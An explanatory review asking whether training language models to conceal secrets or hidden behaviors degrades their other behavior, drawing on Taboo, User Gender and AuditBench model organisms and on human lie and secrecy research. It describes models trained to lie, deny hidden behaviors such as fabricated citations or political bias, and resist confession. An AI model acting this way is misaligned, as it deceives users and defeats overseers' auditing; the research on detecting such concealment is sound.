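# Does training a model to conceal information degrade or distort its other behavior?

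## What concealment training is and how its side effects are measured

Concealment training rewards a language model for not revealing something it knows or does. The model may stay silent, change the subject or deny it. Developers sometimes want a model to keep a fact or an instruction private, and researchers build secretive models to test methods for uncovering secrets. A language model stores what it has learned in one shared set of numbers, called weights, and training on any subject adjusts them. Training a model to keep one secret could therefore change how well it does arithmetic, whether it tells the truth about other things, or how accurately it describes its own habits. The question is whether such changes occur, and how much of the change comes from the concealment itself.

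In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a Taboo model, based on the board game in which players describe a word without saying it. They made 20 versions from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, each with its own secret English noun. In the training conversations, which ran for three to five turns, the assistant hinted at the word through its etymology or associations, and the user either guessed wrong or asked for another hint. The word never appears in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The trained models hint competently and do not confirm the word even when a player names it. None of the 20 revealed its word when the researchers asked for it directly, in various phrasings. The models had certainly learned their words, though, because a second language model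 that read only their hints named the right word at least once in ten tries for 95% of them.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the Taboo model, trained on 300 conversations plus extra examples that trained it not to reveal its secret. The paper also introduced a subtler model, called User Gender. Its 500 training examples are first-person questions about health, lifestyle and similar topics, with answers that fit a user of one particular gender. Further examples teach it to deny knowing the user's gender. For example, it gives advice suited to a woman, then replies that it has no information about whether the user is a woman.

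### Withholding, evading, lying and not knowing

The most common definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so omitting information is not lying. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also requires an insincere statement for a lie and distinguishes lying from withholding information. A Taboo model withholds information when it gives a hint instead of its secret word, evades when it answers a direct question with a joke, and lies when it answers "no" to a guess it believes is correct. An ordinary model with no secret word can truthfully answer "I don't have one" when asked for it.

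That last possibility makes a model's answers poor evidence. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has it, so only that model is lying. To label such cases, they credit a model with believing a claim if any of three conditions holds: clear evidence for the claim appeared earlier in the conversation, the model affirms the claim once an incentive to deny it is gone, or the model succeeded on training data it could only fit by taking the claim to be true. Taboo meets the third condition because giving good hints requires knowing the word. Instead of relying on answers, some researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth or falsehood from the model's internal activations.

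A false answer may not be a lie, even if the model was deliberately trained to give it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that learned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. Training may even have taught it that the right answer is different when the user is Alice. Role-play also makes lies harder to identify, because a model playing a deceitful character may treat the whole exchange as fiction.

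The worry applies to many of the models that researchers use. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available models with trained-in secrets and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One test asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, where the grammar forces a choice between a male and a female speaker. On questions of this type, the earlier User Gender model trained to treat users as female still assumed a man 23% of the time. On two-option questions, Cywiński and colleagues had found that their models did about as well as a model without the training that was given the gender in its prompt. Both results can be right, because the knowledge may be present for some questions and missing for others.

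Concealment training can produce either a narrow reflex, such as "deny when the topic is gender", or a more general tendency to assert what the model represents as false, and it rewards both equally. The difference matters for side effects because the general tendency could more plausibly spread to other behavior.

### How researchers build a model that conceals

All of these models were made by fine-tuning, which is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization also uses bad examples, raising the probability of answers marked good and lowering the probability of those marked bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) accepts good and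 bad answers that are not paired. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can study the flaw or test ways of finding it. Taboo is one example, and others have a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In Taboo, a model learns a secret and learns to hide it at the same time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of 56 model organisms, separates these into two steps, one after the other. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviors, which are habits, preferences or rules that a model follows and has learned not to admit. One version always flatters the user, another makes up citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and a third quietly favors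 Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The first stage teaches the model the behavior in one of two ways. One is to train it on 6,000 chat transcripts. The assistant displays the behavior in half of them, and the other half are ordinary conversations that keep the model's behavior normal in other contexts. The other way is synthetic document training, in which the model learns the behavior from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations where PRISM-4 displayed it. Both methods store what the model learns in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones.

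After stage one, many models readily admitted what they did, so stage two trains against confession. An automated interrogator extracts admissions from a language model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrites those answers to remove the admissions. The model organism is then trained with one of two methods. SFT trains it to imitate the cleaned answers, and KTO also uses the original confessions, marking them as bad and the cleaned answers as good. Both methods mix in 1,000 demonstrations of the hidden behavior so that the model keeps the behavior while learning to conceal it. This stage trains a second adapter while the first stays frozen. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways to instill them and two ways to suppress confession gives 56 models. Stage two lowers the confession rate, which is the share of answers in which a questioned model states its hidden behavior.

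### Why training on one prompt changes answers to others

A little calculus shows how a lesson about one question reaches another. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. One step of SFT on the example $(x, y)$ moves the weights in the direction that raises $\log p(y \mid x)$ fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)$$

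Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the quantity rises as that weight rises. Now take a different prompt $x'$ and some answer to it, $y'$. For a small step, the change in $\log p(y' \mid x')$ is roughly its own gradient multiplied, entry by entry, with the change in the weights and then summed:

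$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \; \nabla_\theta \log p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)$$

The dot stands for that multiply-and-sum, the dot product. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the same expression for a general loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Setting the loss to $-\log p$ gives the version above. The sign of the product matters most. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a positive product means that the training step also reduces the error on the second example, and a negative product means that the step increases it.

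Suppose a model has only two weights and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The training example is "Do you have a secret word?" with the answer "No", and its gradient is (3, 1).

- For "Do you have hidden instructions?" with the answer "No", let the gradient be (2, 1). The dot product is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7, and the log probability rises by 0.07. A denial that had a probability of 40% now has about 43%.
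- For "Did you invent that citation?" with the answer "Yes", let the gradient be (−2, 1). The product is −5, and an honest admission falls from 40% to about 38%.
- For "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris", let the gradient be (−1, 3). The product is −3 + 3 = 0, and nothing changes.

At least in small networks, training on one example mainly changes predictions for similar examples. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits for one step on a "4" and then looked at its predictions for other images. The classifier now gave the label "4" more probability when shown a "9", which looks like a "4", but its predictions for a "0" hardly changed. This suggests that a model trained to deny something should first repeat that denial wrongly on questions it represents as similar to the trained ones. The analysis is harder for language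 models because their answers are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless requests, applies the one-step analysis only to the first token, on the grounds that it largely determines whether a refusal follows.

The formula holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent, since other optimizers change the weights by a different rule. Garima and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with 240,000 weights and found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. This supports the calculus but is little evidence that the formula stays accurate over thousands of steps in a model with 70 billion weights. Ren grants that the higher-order terms it neglects can matter over a long run. Preference optimization adds complications because it also makes some answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics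 of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation for a known effect of running DPO too long on answers the model did not generate itself, which is that even the desired answers become less likely. This kind of side effect would occur whatever the training data were about.

### Three effects and one comparison

The formula doesn't determine which answers will change, so researchers have to measure the side effects. They can look for worse performance, such as less fluent text, neglected instructions, or more mistakes on unrelated questions. They can also look for wider dishonesty, where the model begins to deny or invent things that nobody trained it to hide. A related but more extreme effect is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful or dishonest behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. Finally, they can look for distorted self-report,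 where the model describes itself less accurately. That would mean either damage to its introspective access (its ability to report its own behavior correctly without seeing examples of it) or a new unwillingness to use it, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A model could show any one of these effects without the others.

Whatever the measure, a model organism differs from the model it came from in at least three respects. It has a new behavior, it has had more training, and it has learned to conceal. Only the last is of interest here, and the comparison that isolates it is

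$$\text{effect of concealment} = S(\text{behavior} + \text{concealment}) - S(\text{behavior} + \text{neutral})$$

where $S$ is the score on some test and "neutral" stands for an equal amount of further training with no concealment in it. The second model is the matched control. The numbers below are invented, and show what goes wrong without one.

| Model (invented scores) | Unrelated questions answered correctly | Correct statements about its other habits |
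|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 80% | 60% |
| Behavior training only | 76% | 74% |
| Behavior, then neutral training | 73% | 75% |
| Behavior, then concealment training | 72% | 60% |

When the concealing model is compared with the base model, concealment training seems to lower scores on unrelated questions by eight points and leave self-knowledge unchanged. The drops are one point and fifteen points, respectively, when it is compared with the matched control. The base-model comparison overstates the effect on unrelated questions because it includes damage that any extra training would have done. It also hides a real loss in self-knowledge, because behavior training had taught the model something about itself and concealment training cancelled that gain. The model with behavior training only is a better baseline than the base model, but it too has had less training than the concealing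 model.

AuditBench's two adapters would make it fairly easy to build a matched control by keeping the first and training the second on ordinary material. Sheshadri and colleagues instead compared a few finished models with the untouched base model, after tracing one apparent side effect to a bug in the training data. The ordinary material should match the concealment data in quantity, length and format. It should also include the same 1,000 demonstrations of the hidden behavior, or the behavior may fade in one model and not in the other. Small, repetitive datasets also have side effects of their own. Cywiński and colleagues feared they would create artificial patterns in the models' activations, so they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into their Taboo and User Gender data. Two training runs on identical data rarely produce identical scores, so a one-point difference like the one in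 the table means little until several runs repeat it.

A matched control doesn't show which part of the concealment causes the damage. Stage two trains a model to deny a behavior it has, so its denials are false. Researchers could train a model that never had the behavior on the same denials, which would then be true, and compare each model with its own neutral control. If both models degrade by the same amount, the habit of denying causes the damage and the falsehood of the denials adds nothing.

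## The mental effort of telling a lie

The effect of lying is easier to isolate in people than in language models, because one person can answer the same question truthfully and then falsely. People are usually slower and make more mistakes when they lie. This difference is called the lie cost, and many psychologists take it as a sign that lying requires more mental work than telling the truth. If they are right, frequent lying might leave people with less capacity for other tasks. Lying might also become easier with practice until it requires no extra effort.

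### From the question to the lie

Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017), in *Lying Takes Time*, call activation-decision-construction-action theory (ADCAT; Walczyk and colleagues, 2014) the most elaborate cognitive theory of deception. Suppose a manager asks an employee whether a report is finished, and it isn't. The question brings the true answer to mind from long-term memory (activation). The employee decides whether and how to lie (decision), then makes up an answer that fits what the manager already knows, such as "yes, I'm just checking the figures" (construction). The employee then says it while trying to look relaxed and watching whether the manager believes it (action). Throughout, the employee has to keep the true answer in mind so that the lie doesn't contradict known facts, but also keep it from slipping out.

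Any of these steps can add to the effort. Walczyk and colleagues also predicted that lying would be harder when the true answer is very familiar and easier when the liar has rehearsed.

In most experiments, participants lie by pressing a key. In the Sheffield lie test, which Spence and colleagues introduced in 2001, a color tells them whether to lie. In *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012), students first truthfully answered 72 questions about what they had done that day. The questions then appeared one at a time on a screen, with the words YES and NO beside them in blue or yellow. For half of the students, blue meant "tell the truth" and yellow meant "lie". Suppose one of these students drank water that morning and sees the question "Did you drink water?" The student should press NO if the labels are yellow and YES if they are blue, and pressing the other key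 counts as an error. If the student takes 1,300 milliseconds (ms) to answer truthfully and 1,480 ms to lie, the lie cost is 180 ms.

Verschuere and in ´t Hout (2016), in *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying*, point out that this procedure leaves out half of ADCAT. Participants are told when to lie, so they don't have to decide, and they have no listener to convince. Only activation and construction remain, and construction is minimal because the lie is just the opposite word. Those two steps are still enough to make lying slower and more error-prone. Verschuere and in ´t Hout gave a version of the test to violent offenders in Dutch forensic institutions, and the 50 men in the final sample made errors on 32% of lies and 18% of truthful answers. Their lies took 1,525 ms on average and their truthful answers 1,422 ms. Men with stronger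 psychopathic traits did not reliably find lying any easier.

Other experiments test the steps of lying more directly. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed people a colored square and had them name either its color or a false one. The extra time needed to lie was greater when they could choose among two or three false colors than when only one was available, which suggests that constructing a lie takes effort. Contrary to expectation, the extra time was smaller when participants chose for themselves whether to lie than when they followed an instruction. In the first experiment, however, they registered their choice before the square appeared, so the measured time didn't include the decision.

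Some evidence also suggests that the truth comes to mind first. In *Lying Relies on the Truth*, Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere (2014) displayed either the true or the false answer alongside each question as a distraction, and Suchotzki and colleagues cite the results as support for this idea. They also cite an experiment in which people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii controller toward one of two options. When people lied, their arms initially veered toward the true answer.

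It is less certain that liars actively suppress the truth. The extra time needed to lie normally grows as answers get slower, and Debey, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception*, reasoned that successful suppression would make it level off. They saw this only in people who needed relatively little extra time to lie, whom they took to be better at suppression. But they used that same extra time to define the group, so a separate measure of the ability to suppress a response would make the result more convincing.

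### How large the cost is

Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants. All the studies timed answers by computer and included at least 20 lies and 20 truthful answers per person. Lies took 115 ms longer on average, and 180 ms longer in the Sheffield test. The standardized effect was *d* = 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large, but this *d* is easy to misread. The formula is

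$$d = \frac{M_{\text{lie}} - M_{\text{truth}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{lie}}^2 + s_{\text{truth}}^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\text{lie}}\,s_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where $M$ is the average response time, $s$ is the standard deviation across people, and $r$ is the correlation between people's lying times and their truthful times. The denominator is therefore the spread of individual lie costs. For the offenders, the standard deviations were 284 and 250 ms and the correlation was 0.89, so the denominator is about 130 ms and *d* is 103/130, or 0.79. Dividing by the ordinary spread of response times, about 267 ms, would give only 0.39.

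A large *d* here means the slowdown is consistent from person to person. If individual slowdowns follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.26 implies that about 90% of people are slower when they lie. It doesn't mean anyone could spot a lie by timing a single answer.

The meta-analysis covers only response times, so evidence on errors comes from individual experiments. In *When deception becomes easy* (Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015), 121 students made errors on 18.9% of lies and 14.6% of truthful answers, a much smaller gap than among the offenders.

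The delay caused by lying varied greatly among the 114 studies. It was smallest (*d* = 0.82) in the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, where truthful and deceptive responses come in separate blocks and participants may find it easier to control their speed. It was also smaller when experimenters urged people to lie as convincingly as possible, although those studies differed from the rest in other ways. The number of trials and the pace of the test made no significant difference. Suchotzki and colleagues separately analyzed 17 studies in which participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, and found an effect of 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants can beat the test by slowing down when they tell the truth, so the delay can disappear from the data even if lying is no easier.

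### What practice changes

Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) used the Sheffield test to find out whether frequent lying makes lying easier. Their 42 students lied on half the questions in a first phase, completed 540 training trials, and then lied on half the questions again in a final phase. During training, one group lied on 75% of the questions, a second on 50% and a third on 25%. The researchers set these proportions by dividing the questions into two sets. On the trained questions, the first group always lied and the third always told the truth. On the untrained questions, which also appeared during training, every group lied half the time.

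| Lie cost in ms | Lied on 75% in training | Lied on 50% | Lied on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questions, before training | 222 | 148 | 163 |
| Untrained questions, during training | 53 | 145 | 239 |
| Untrained questions, after training | 180 | 171 | 127 |
| Trained questions, before training | 111 | 226 | 189 |
| Trained questions, after training | 24 | 131 | 269 |

During training, lying became easier for the frequent liars even on the untrained questions, but this benefit disappeared once everyone returned to lying half the time. On the trained questions, the groups still differed after training, and errors followed the same pattern. The frequent liars then made slightly fewer errors on those questions when lying than when telling the truth, while the error rate of the group that had mostly told the truth was 4 percentage points higher when lying.

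The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than it appears in the table. Even before training, the frequent liars had the smallest gap in performance between lying and telling the truth on the trained questions. The groups also differed significantly only in how much their errors changed, not in how much their response times changed.

One possible explanation is that people who lie most of the time rarely have to switch from telling the truth to lying, and switching tasks takes time. In their 2015 experiments, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues removed this advantage by making lies and truths strictly alternate on the questions they analyzed. Lying still raised the error rate by only 1.5 points in the group that lied most, compared with 7.2 points in the group that lied least, but the effect no longer appeared in response times. In a second experiment, with 68 participants, the proportion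 of lies mattered less when some questions were preceded by a cue telling participants whether to lie or tell the truth. The researchers concluded that people who lie most of the time keep the goal of lying active and partly neglect the goal of telling the truth. On this account, much of the practice effect is a temporary readiness to lie, which would explain why it faded quickly on the untrained questions.

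Other studies disagree about whether practice reduces the delay caused by lying. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hu and colleagues eliminated the delay in 2012 by telling participants to speed up and giving them 360 extra lies to practice. The instruction alone reduced the delay but did not eliminate it. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) found the same delay whether or not people were prepared to deceive. *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials* (2024) found that almost all participants were slower when they lied, and that the delay did not steadily rise or fall during the experiment. Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) suggest that some earlier studies found little effect of practice because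 they mixed truths and lies too evenly for either to become a habit.

Mazzuca and colleagues tested whether training on a task that doesn't involve lying could also reduce the extra time people take to lie. They drew on research on the Simon task, in which people respond to a stimulus's color and are faster when it appears on the same side as the correct key, even though its position is irrelevant. Both this task and lying seem to require people to override an automatic response. Sixty-four students took a lying test twice. Between the tests, one group of 16 practiced pressing the right key for squares on the left and the left key for squares on the right. The extra time this group took to lie fell from 584 to 392 ms.

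This is weak evidence of transfer, because the extra time needed to lie also fell in the other three groups. It fell by 121 ms among students who just waited for five minutes, so the spatial training would explain only about 70 ms of the decline in its group. None of the declines in the other groups was statistically significant on its own, but that doesn't show that they were smaller than the decline in the spatial group. The researchers' preferred statistical model supported an effect of the training, but a fuller model showed no significant interaction.

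In 2009, Osman and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from lying to another task, which is closer to looking for a side effect of lying. According to Mazzuca and colleagues, people who had practiced lying then took the Stroop test, in which they name the ink color of a word that may spell a different color, and they did better on the conflicting words. If the result holds up, practice at lying improved performance on an unrelated task.

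### When lying might be easier

Not everyone accepts that lying is inherently harder. Information Manipulation Theory 2, which McCornack and colleagues proposed in 2014, predicts that lying is harder when the truth comes readily to mind or the lie requires a search through memory, and easier when the reverse is true. A dinner guest, for example, may find "it was delicious" much easier to say than an honest and tactful opinion of the food. ADCAT also allows that simple or well-rehearsed lies can be easy, so the two theories disagree less than their supporters' emphasis suggests.

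Suchotzki and colleagues reply that none of their 114 studies found truthful answers to be significantly slower than lies. They had excluded one study with an enormous effect in that direction, but with good reason. "Yes" answers in that study were rare and always truthful, so the slow truthful answers may only have reflected an unusual key press. A more serious problem is that these studies used questions like "Did you drink water?", whose true answers come to mind almost immediately. Both theories predict that lying will be harder in that case. The meta-analysis therefore establishes that lying is harder when the truth is easy to retrieve, but it hardly tests the cases that McCornack and colleagues have in mind.

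The delay also nearly disappears in conversation. Two older meta-analyses, mostly of interviews, found effects of 0.02 and 0.13, and *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a third, covering 41 studies, with an effect of 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues blame poor measurement, because the older studies often used stopwatches, recorded few answers and didn't ask people to respond quickly. Preparation could also matter, since Williams and colleagues cite two reviews in which liars were reliably slower only when they had not rehearsed their answers.

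### Adding mental load

If lying uses up mental capacity, giving people a second task should make it harder. Cognitive lie detection is based on this idea. An interviewer might ask suspects to tell their story in reverse order, expecting liars to struggle more than honest people. Sporer (2016), in *Deception and Cognitive Load*, recalculated the results of a well-known study of this technique. When people told their stories backward, liars hesitated more and gave fewer details about what they had heard, as expected. But they also moved their legs and feet more, although mental load should make people move less. Sporer argues that nervousness and failed attempts at self-control must be part of the explanation. The original study collected 16 measures but reported only the nine with at least marginally significant effects. In 2018, Levine, Blair and Carpenter critically re-examined a meta-analysis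 by Vrij, Fisher and Blank that had supported the cognitive approach.

The prediction fails for response times. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments with 792 participants, who lied and told the truth with and without a burden such as remembering a string of letters, losing sleep or answering in a foreign language. Without the burden, truthful answers took 1,019 ms on average and lies took 1,205 ms. With it, truthful answers slowed to 1,054 ms while lies barely changed, at 1,201 ms. The extra time needed to lie therefore shrank from 186 to 147 ms, a small but statistically significant reduction (*g* = −0.18, where *g* is closely related to *d*). The burden significantly increased this difference in only two of the 21 experiments and significantly decreased it in eight.

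Verschuere and colleagues speculate that load interferes with the quick retrieval of the truth, which normally gives honest answers their advantage. The reduction was clearest in the three foreign-language experiments (*g* = −0.56), while the 12 that used an additional task showed no significant change. It also came mainly from unpublished studies (average effect −0.34, compared with −0.02 in published ones), and some of the burdens may not have been very demanding. Still, these results make it hard to treat the extra time that lying takes as a measure of how much capacity it takes away from other tasks, because an added burden should have slowed the lies if lying were already close to the limit of what people can manage.

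Almost all of the response-time evidence concerns lies that an experimenter requested and that take a second or two to tell. Usually nobody is misled, and Suchotzki and colleagues note that many definitions of deception require an attempt, without warning, to make someone believe something false. Van Bockstaele and colleagues measured the effects of training only within the same session and on more questions of the same kind. They did not test whether the students later became less honest, performed worse at other work or judged their own habits less accurately. Studies of secrecy and thought suppression come closer to measuring such lasting effects. Only experiments on language models can settle whether lying takes them any similar extra effort.

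## What keeping secrets and repeated lying do to people's other behavior

Lying delays a person's response by a fraction of a second, and the delay ends when the lie does. Hiding a debt or an affair for years might change people in more lasting ways, and might affect tasks and conversations unrelated to the secret. Psychologists have studied four ways this could happen. The secret could keep intruding on people's thoughts, hiding it could make them worse at whatever they do next, denying it could damage their memory, and small lies could make larger ones easier to tell.

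### Preoccupation with the secret

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) breaks down the preoccupation model of secrecy, which Lane and Wegner proposed in 1995, into four steps. Suppose an employee has secretly accepted a job with a competitor. To avoid letting it slip, the employee tries not to think about the new job. The thought comes back anyway, and the employee tries harder to suppress it. This cycle can escalate into an obsession that continues long after the secret is out.

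The model builds on research into thought suppression. In the main experiment of *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987), people spoke their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they failed. They could not keep the bear out of their minds, and when the researchers then asked them to think about it for five minutes, they mentioned it more often than people who had been free to think about it from the start. In a second experiment, giving people one specific thought to turn to instead reduced this rebound.

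In four studies, Lane and Wegner found support for each step of their model and evidence that a secret comes to mind more easily than other memories. But some of the secrets were trivial, such as the word "mountain", which participants had to hide from others much as a Taboo model hides its noun. Slepian, Chun and Mason objected in *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017) that hiding such a word may have little in common with hiding an affair from a spouse. They also argued that psychologists had been wrong to look for the harm in the act of concealing. They define secrecy as the intention to conceal something, so a person can have a secret while alone and may rarely need to do anything to protect it.

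To study real secrets, Slepian and colleagues asked 2,000 people to describe one they were keeping, and sorted the answers into 38 categories. They then gave the list to new groups of 200 people, who were keeping about 13 of these kinds of secret on average. Two of the groups estimated how often in the past 30 days they had hidden each secret while interacting with the person they were keeping it from, and how often their minds had wandered to it when that person was absent. People in the first group hid a secret 1.8 times a month and thought about it 4.2 times, compared with 2.4 and 4.8 times in the second group.

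Participants also rated the effect of each secret on their lives, from −6 (much worse) to 6 (much better). The more often their minds wandered to a secret, the more harm they attributed to it. How often they hid it made no significant difference. Both results held when the researchers took into account how important the secret was and how unusual people thought it was.

The association is small, however. In one of the statistical models, each extra episode of mind-wandering in a month was associated with a rating 0.02 points lower on a 13-point scale, so ten extra episodes would correspond to a rating only 0.2 points lower. The figure for each act of hiding was 0.01 points, and the two margins of error overlapped, so this is weak evidence that thinking about a secret does more harm than hiding it.

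It is also hard to tell whether mind-wandering to a secret makes people feel worse or feeling worse makes their minds wander to it. *Secrecy in Everyday Life*, which followed people in daily life, found that feeling worse about a secret made mind-wandering to it more likely. Mason, Brown and colleagues (2013) had already warned in *Driver of discontent or escape vehicle* that a causal link between mind-wandering and unhappiness would be difficult to establish. Slepian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the underlying experience by also asking about former secrets. People's minds wandered to current secrets about 1.6 more times a month than to former ones. But this difference may arise because people choose to reveal the secrets that trouble them least, or because secrets become less important with age.

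Studies that track people over time help show whether thoughts of a secret come before distress. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* combined a 14-day diary study of 240 people with a study that questioned another 207 repeatedly over a week. When a secret came to mind spontaneously, people felt worse both at that moment and about two hours later. Deliberately thinking about a secret had no such association. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?* (Bedrov and Gable, 2023) found that people who felt more burdened by a secret reported more depression and anxiety two to three weeks later. An unhappy relationship, for example, could still cause both the intrusive thoughts and the later distress.

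This research measured moods, health and relationships. Slepian and colleagues cite other studies in which mind-wandering harmed performance on the task at hand, so a preoccupying secret could plausibly make someone worse at unrelated work, but these surveys didn't have participants do any.

### Performance after concealment

In four studies published in 2014, Critcher and Ferguson tested whether concealing something affects performance. According to Medical Xpress (2013), all four used variations of one procedure, in which participants were interviewed. In the first three studies, some participants had to hide their sexual orientation during the interview. In the fourth, some had to avoid certain words. Those who had concealed something then did worse on tests of intellectual ability, physical stamina and executive function, which is the capacity to control attention and override impulses.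 They also showed less restraint with other people.

People concealing something in conversation have to monitor what they are about to say and change it if it would give the secret away. Critcher attributed the decline in executive function to the monitoring, which has to continue even when nothing needs changing. That decline appears to conflict with a 2009 finding by Osman and colleagues that practice at lying improved performance on the Stroop test, a common measure of executive function.

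Critcher and Ferguson interpreted the decline as ego depletion. According to this theory, which Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998, self-control is a limited resource, and any demanding task leaves less of it for the next. The theory now looks less secure than it once did. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their meta-analysis of published experiments had found a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.62). But when another team reanalyzed the data and corrected for publication bias, the effect was close to zero.

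Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organized a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, and it failed. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the first task may have been too easy to deplete anyone. In the original version, participants got used to crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to resist that habit under more complicated rules, and the text was hard to read. The replication kept only the complicated rules. Vohs and colleagues later ran another preregistered project in many laboratories (also discussed in *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review of this and related disputes) and found an average effect of just 0.06. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this project did not settle whether ego depletion exists.

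Neither project asked anyone to hide anything, so a tense interview might still impair people more than crossing out letters does. One result offers some evidence for this. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a stricter meta-analysis that included unpublished studies and found a reliable effect only on standardized test scores. Critcher and Ferguson's test of intellectual ability is the closest of their measures to that. But an effect in one category out of many could easily be a coincidence, and the theory that made Critcher and Ferguson's results believable has lost most of its support. Their findings need a large replication of their own.

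There is better evidence that hiding something hurts emotionally. In *The Costs Of Concealment*, Fortune (2015) studied gay and lesbian people. In one study, participants vividly imagined talking to people in their lives. They felt at least as bad when the person was someone from whom they had to hide their orientation as when it was someone who disapproved of it. In a second study, participants completed measures every three days for 30 days. Those who concealed their orientation at some point reported more anxiety and more burnout, including cognitive burnout, than those who never did. They also felt worse during periods when they concealed it than during periods when they didn't. Because this second comparison is of each person with themselves, stable differences between people can't explain it, but a hostile workplace or family visit could have caused both the hiding and the distress.

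Concealment can also affect how other people respond. In *Hidden Costs of Hiding Stigma*, Newheiser and Barreto report three experiments in which people hid or revealed a stigmatized identity during a social interaction. Hiding it lowered their sense of belonging and could lead to rejection. Someone who is holding back may simply seem less open, so explaining these changes in behavior doesn't require a depleted resource.

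### Memory for what was denied

Lying could also change what liars remember. In 2018 Otgaar and Baker proposed the memory and deception framework, which distinguishes lies by the effort they require. Falsely denying something or pretending to have forgotten it takes little effort, whereas inventing an alternative story takes a lot. They expected easy lies to cause forgetting and elaborate ones to create false memories, because someone who has invented a detailed story may later mistake parts of it for real events. Otgaar (2023) finds that lying often affects memory in similar ways to misleading suggestions from other people.

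Falsely denying something can make people forget that they discussed it. In an experiment that Otgaar and colleagues published in 2014, participants watched a video of a man stealing things, and an experimenter then interviewed them about it. Some answered honestly, while others had to make false denials such as "The man did not steal anything." A week later, everyone answered honestly about which details they had seen in the video and which they had discussed in the interview. The false denials did not affect memory for the video, but participants who had lied were more likely to say that they had never discussed details that had in fact come up (Otgaar and Howe, 2016, *Denial-induced Forgetting*). For example, someone who had denied seeing the man take a ring might remember the ring a week later but insist that nobody had asked about it.

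These participants lost knowledge of their own earlier conduct. If they had merely got used to saying "no", they should also have denied seeing things in the video, and they didn't. Their memory loss is the closest human parallel to a model losing access to its hidden behavior. Otgaar and Howe list replications that used pictures, virtual reality and tests of free recall, all from their own laboratory.

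The effect is easier to demonstrate than to explain. In the original experiment, people's memory of a ring stayed intact. This counts against researchers' suggestion that people suppress a memory in order to deny it, because suppression should make the ring harder to remember.

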